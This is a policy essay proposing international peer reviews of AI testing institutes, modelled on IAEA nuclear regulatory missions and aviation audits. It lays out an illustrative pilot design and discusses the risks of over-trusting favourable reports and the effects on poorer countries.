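ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that uses unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The rise took about eight months, less time than an IRRS mission's self-assessment usually takes. An institute that started its self-assessment in March could have described its methods for testing models that failed almost every puzzle, then sent that description to reviewers after models had solved most of them.

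One test score does not measure how quickly an institute's work becomes outdated. A conflict-of-interest rule written in March was still useful in November, but if models can suddenly do much more, an institute may need new tests and stricter precautions while it runs them. Brundage raises the possibility that some dangerous changes in AI could take hours, minutes or seconds. A visiting team could only check beforehand whether the host had people on duty who could respond that quickly.

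It would therefore make sense for reviewers to look at the law, independence and staffing every three or four years, and at testing methods and precautions every year. They could do much of the yearly review remotely, by asking for the complete file of one recent test at a few days' notice.

The IAEA's six-day mission to Japan in 2007 tried to cover too much in too little time. A short review of an AI body should examine a few subjects closely and list the ones it left out.

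### A pilot in numbers

The following design is an illustration. No government or organisation has proposed it, and the numbers give a rough idea of what a pilot would involve.

| Feature | Illustrative choice |
|---|---|
| Hosts | Four volunteers, including one regulator with legal powers and one small institute |
| Team | Eight reviewers and two coordinators |
| Preparation | Eight weeks, with no more than 40 questions for the host |
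| Visit | Seven working days |
| Scope | Independence, staffing, two complete test files, and precautions during dangerous tests |
| Publication | Full report within eight weeks of the visit, with a confidential annex for security weaknesses |
| Follow-up | Written update after six months and a three-day visit after twelve |
| Closure | Only when the host has finished the work |

The eight reviewers would be three model testers, two regulators from nuclear safety or finance, a computer security specialist, a laboratory assessor and an official from a country without a testing institute. Each would spend ten days preparing, seven on the visit and five on the report. That is 176 working days per review and 704 for all four, or about what just over three people work in a year. These totals exclude the coordinators' time and the hosts' preparation.

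The host would have its report about four months after preparation began. This is still slow for AI, but much faster than an IRRS mission. The reviewers would choose the test files themselves, including one chosen after they arrived. Before the visit, each host would agree to the report's publication without knowing what it would contain.

The pilot should also test whether outside reviewers add anything. Two members of each team could list the problems they find before seeing the host's self-assessment on the third day. The organiser could then count how many serious weaknesses the host had left out. If four reviews found none, the hosts might have been unusually frank, or the method might be too weak to find what the hosts had missed. To help tell which, a host could agree to let a trusted outsider plant a harmless error in one test file, such as a wrong model version, and the organiser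 could check whether the reviewers found it.

Four volunteers would not be typical, because governments that are confident in their institutes would be the first to offer. A successful pilot would therefore show that the method works with willing hosts, but not whether a reluctant government would learn anything from it.

### What a good report could hide

A favourable report could make people trust an institute too much. A developer might announce that an internationally reviewed institute had tested its model, and customers might take this to mean that the model was safe. But the reviewers would have examined only a few of the institute's files, perhaps none on that model. The IAEA gave Japan's nuclear regulator a largely favourable report less than four years before the Fukushima accident.

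The report could reduce this danger by listing on its first page what the team did not examine. It should give no overall grade and carry an expiry date, perhaps twelve months after the visit for findings about testing methods. Institutes could also bar developers from using the review in advertising. But a minister or newspaper could still summarise a careful 60-page report as "passed", and nobody can prevent that.

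This problem would grow if countries used reviews to decide whose test results to accept. A favourable report would then work as a certificate, and an error in it could affect every country that relied on it. AI institutes could limit the damage as accreditation bodies do, by accepting a partner's results only in particular areas. For example, an institute could accept a partner's tests of hacking ability but not its tests of biological risks.

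### Would poorer countries gain?

Most countries will use advanced AI that companies elsewhere developed and foreign institutes tested. These countries have an interest in knowing whether those institutes are competent, and a published review would be better evidence than a company's assurances. An official from Kenya or India who joined a review in London would also see how a large institute works. That experience could be worth more to a small institute than a review of itself.

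Hosting a review is harder to justify for a country with only a handful of AI officials. They might spend two months answering questions and then receive a report telling them to hire more people. In aviation, reviews have sometimes led to practical help. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses, according to Trager and colleagues. AI reviews would need similar help, with money and trainers arranged before the review team arrives.

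In 2024, a UN advisory body proposed a global fund for AI capacity, which could pay for this help. Trager and colleagues would go further and let their proposed organisation monitor companies for countries that could not afford their own regulator. This would save money, but those countries would still need officials who understood the results well enough to act on them.

Poorer countries could suffer if reviews later became a condition for trade. Under Belfield's plan, a country without certified AI rules could not import the most advanced chips. A rich country that failed a review could hire staff and pass the next one, but a poor country might lose the computing power it needed to build expertise. A voluntary review with no penalties avoids this, and governments that join a pilot should agree in writing that nobody may use its findings to restrict trade.
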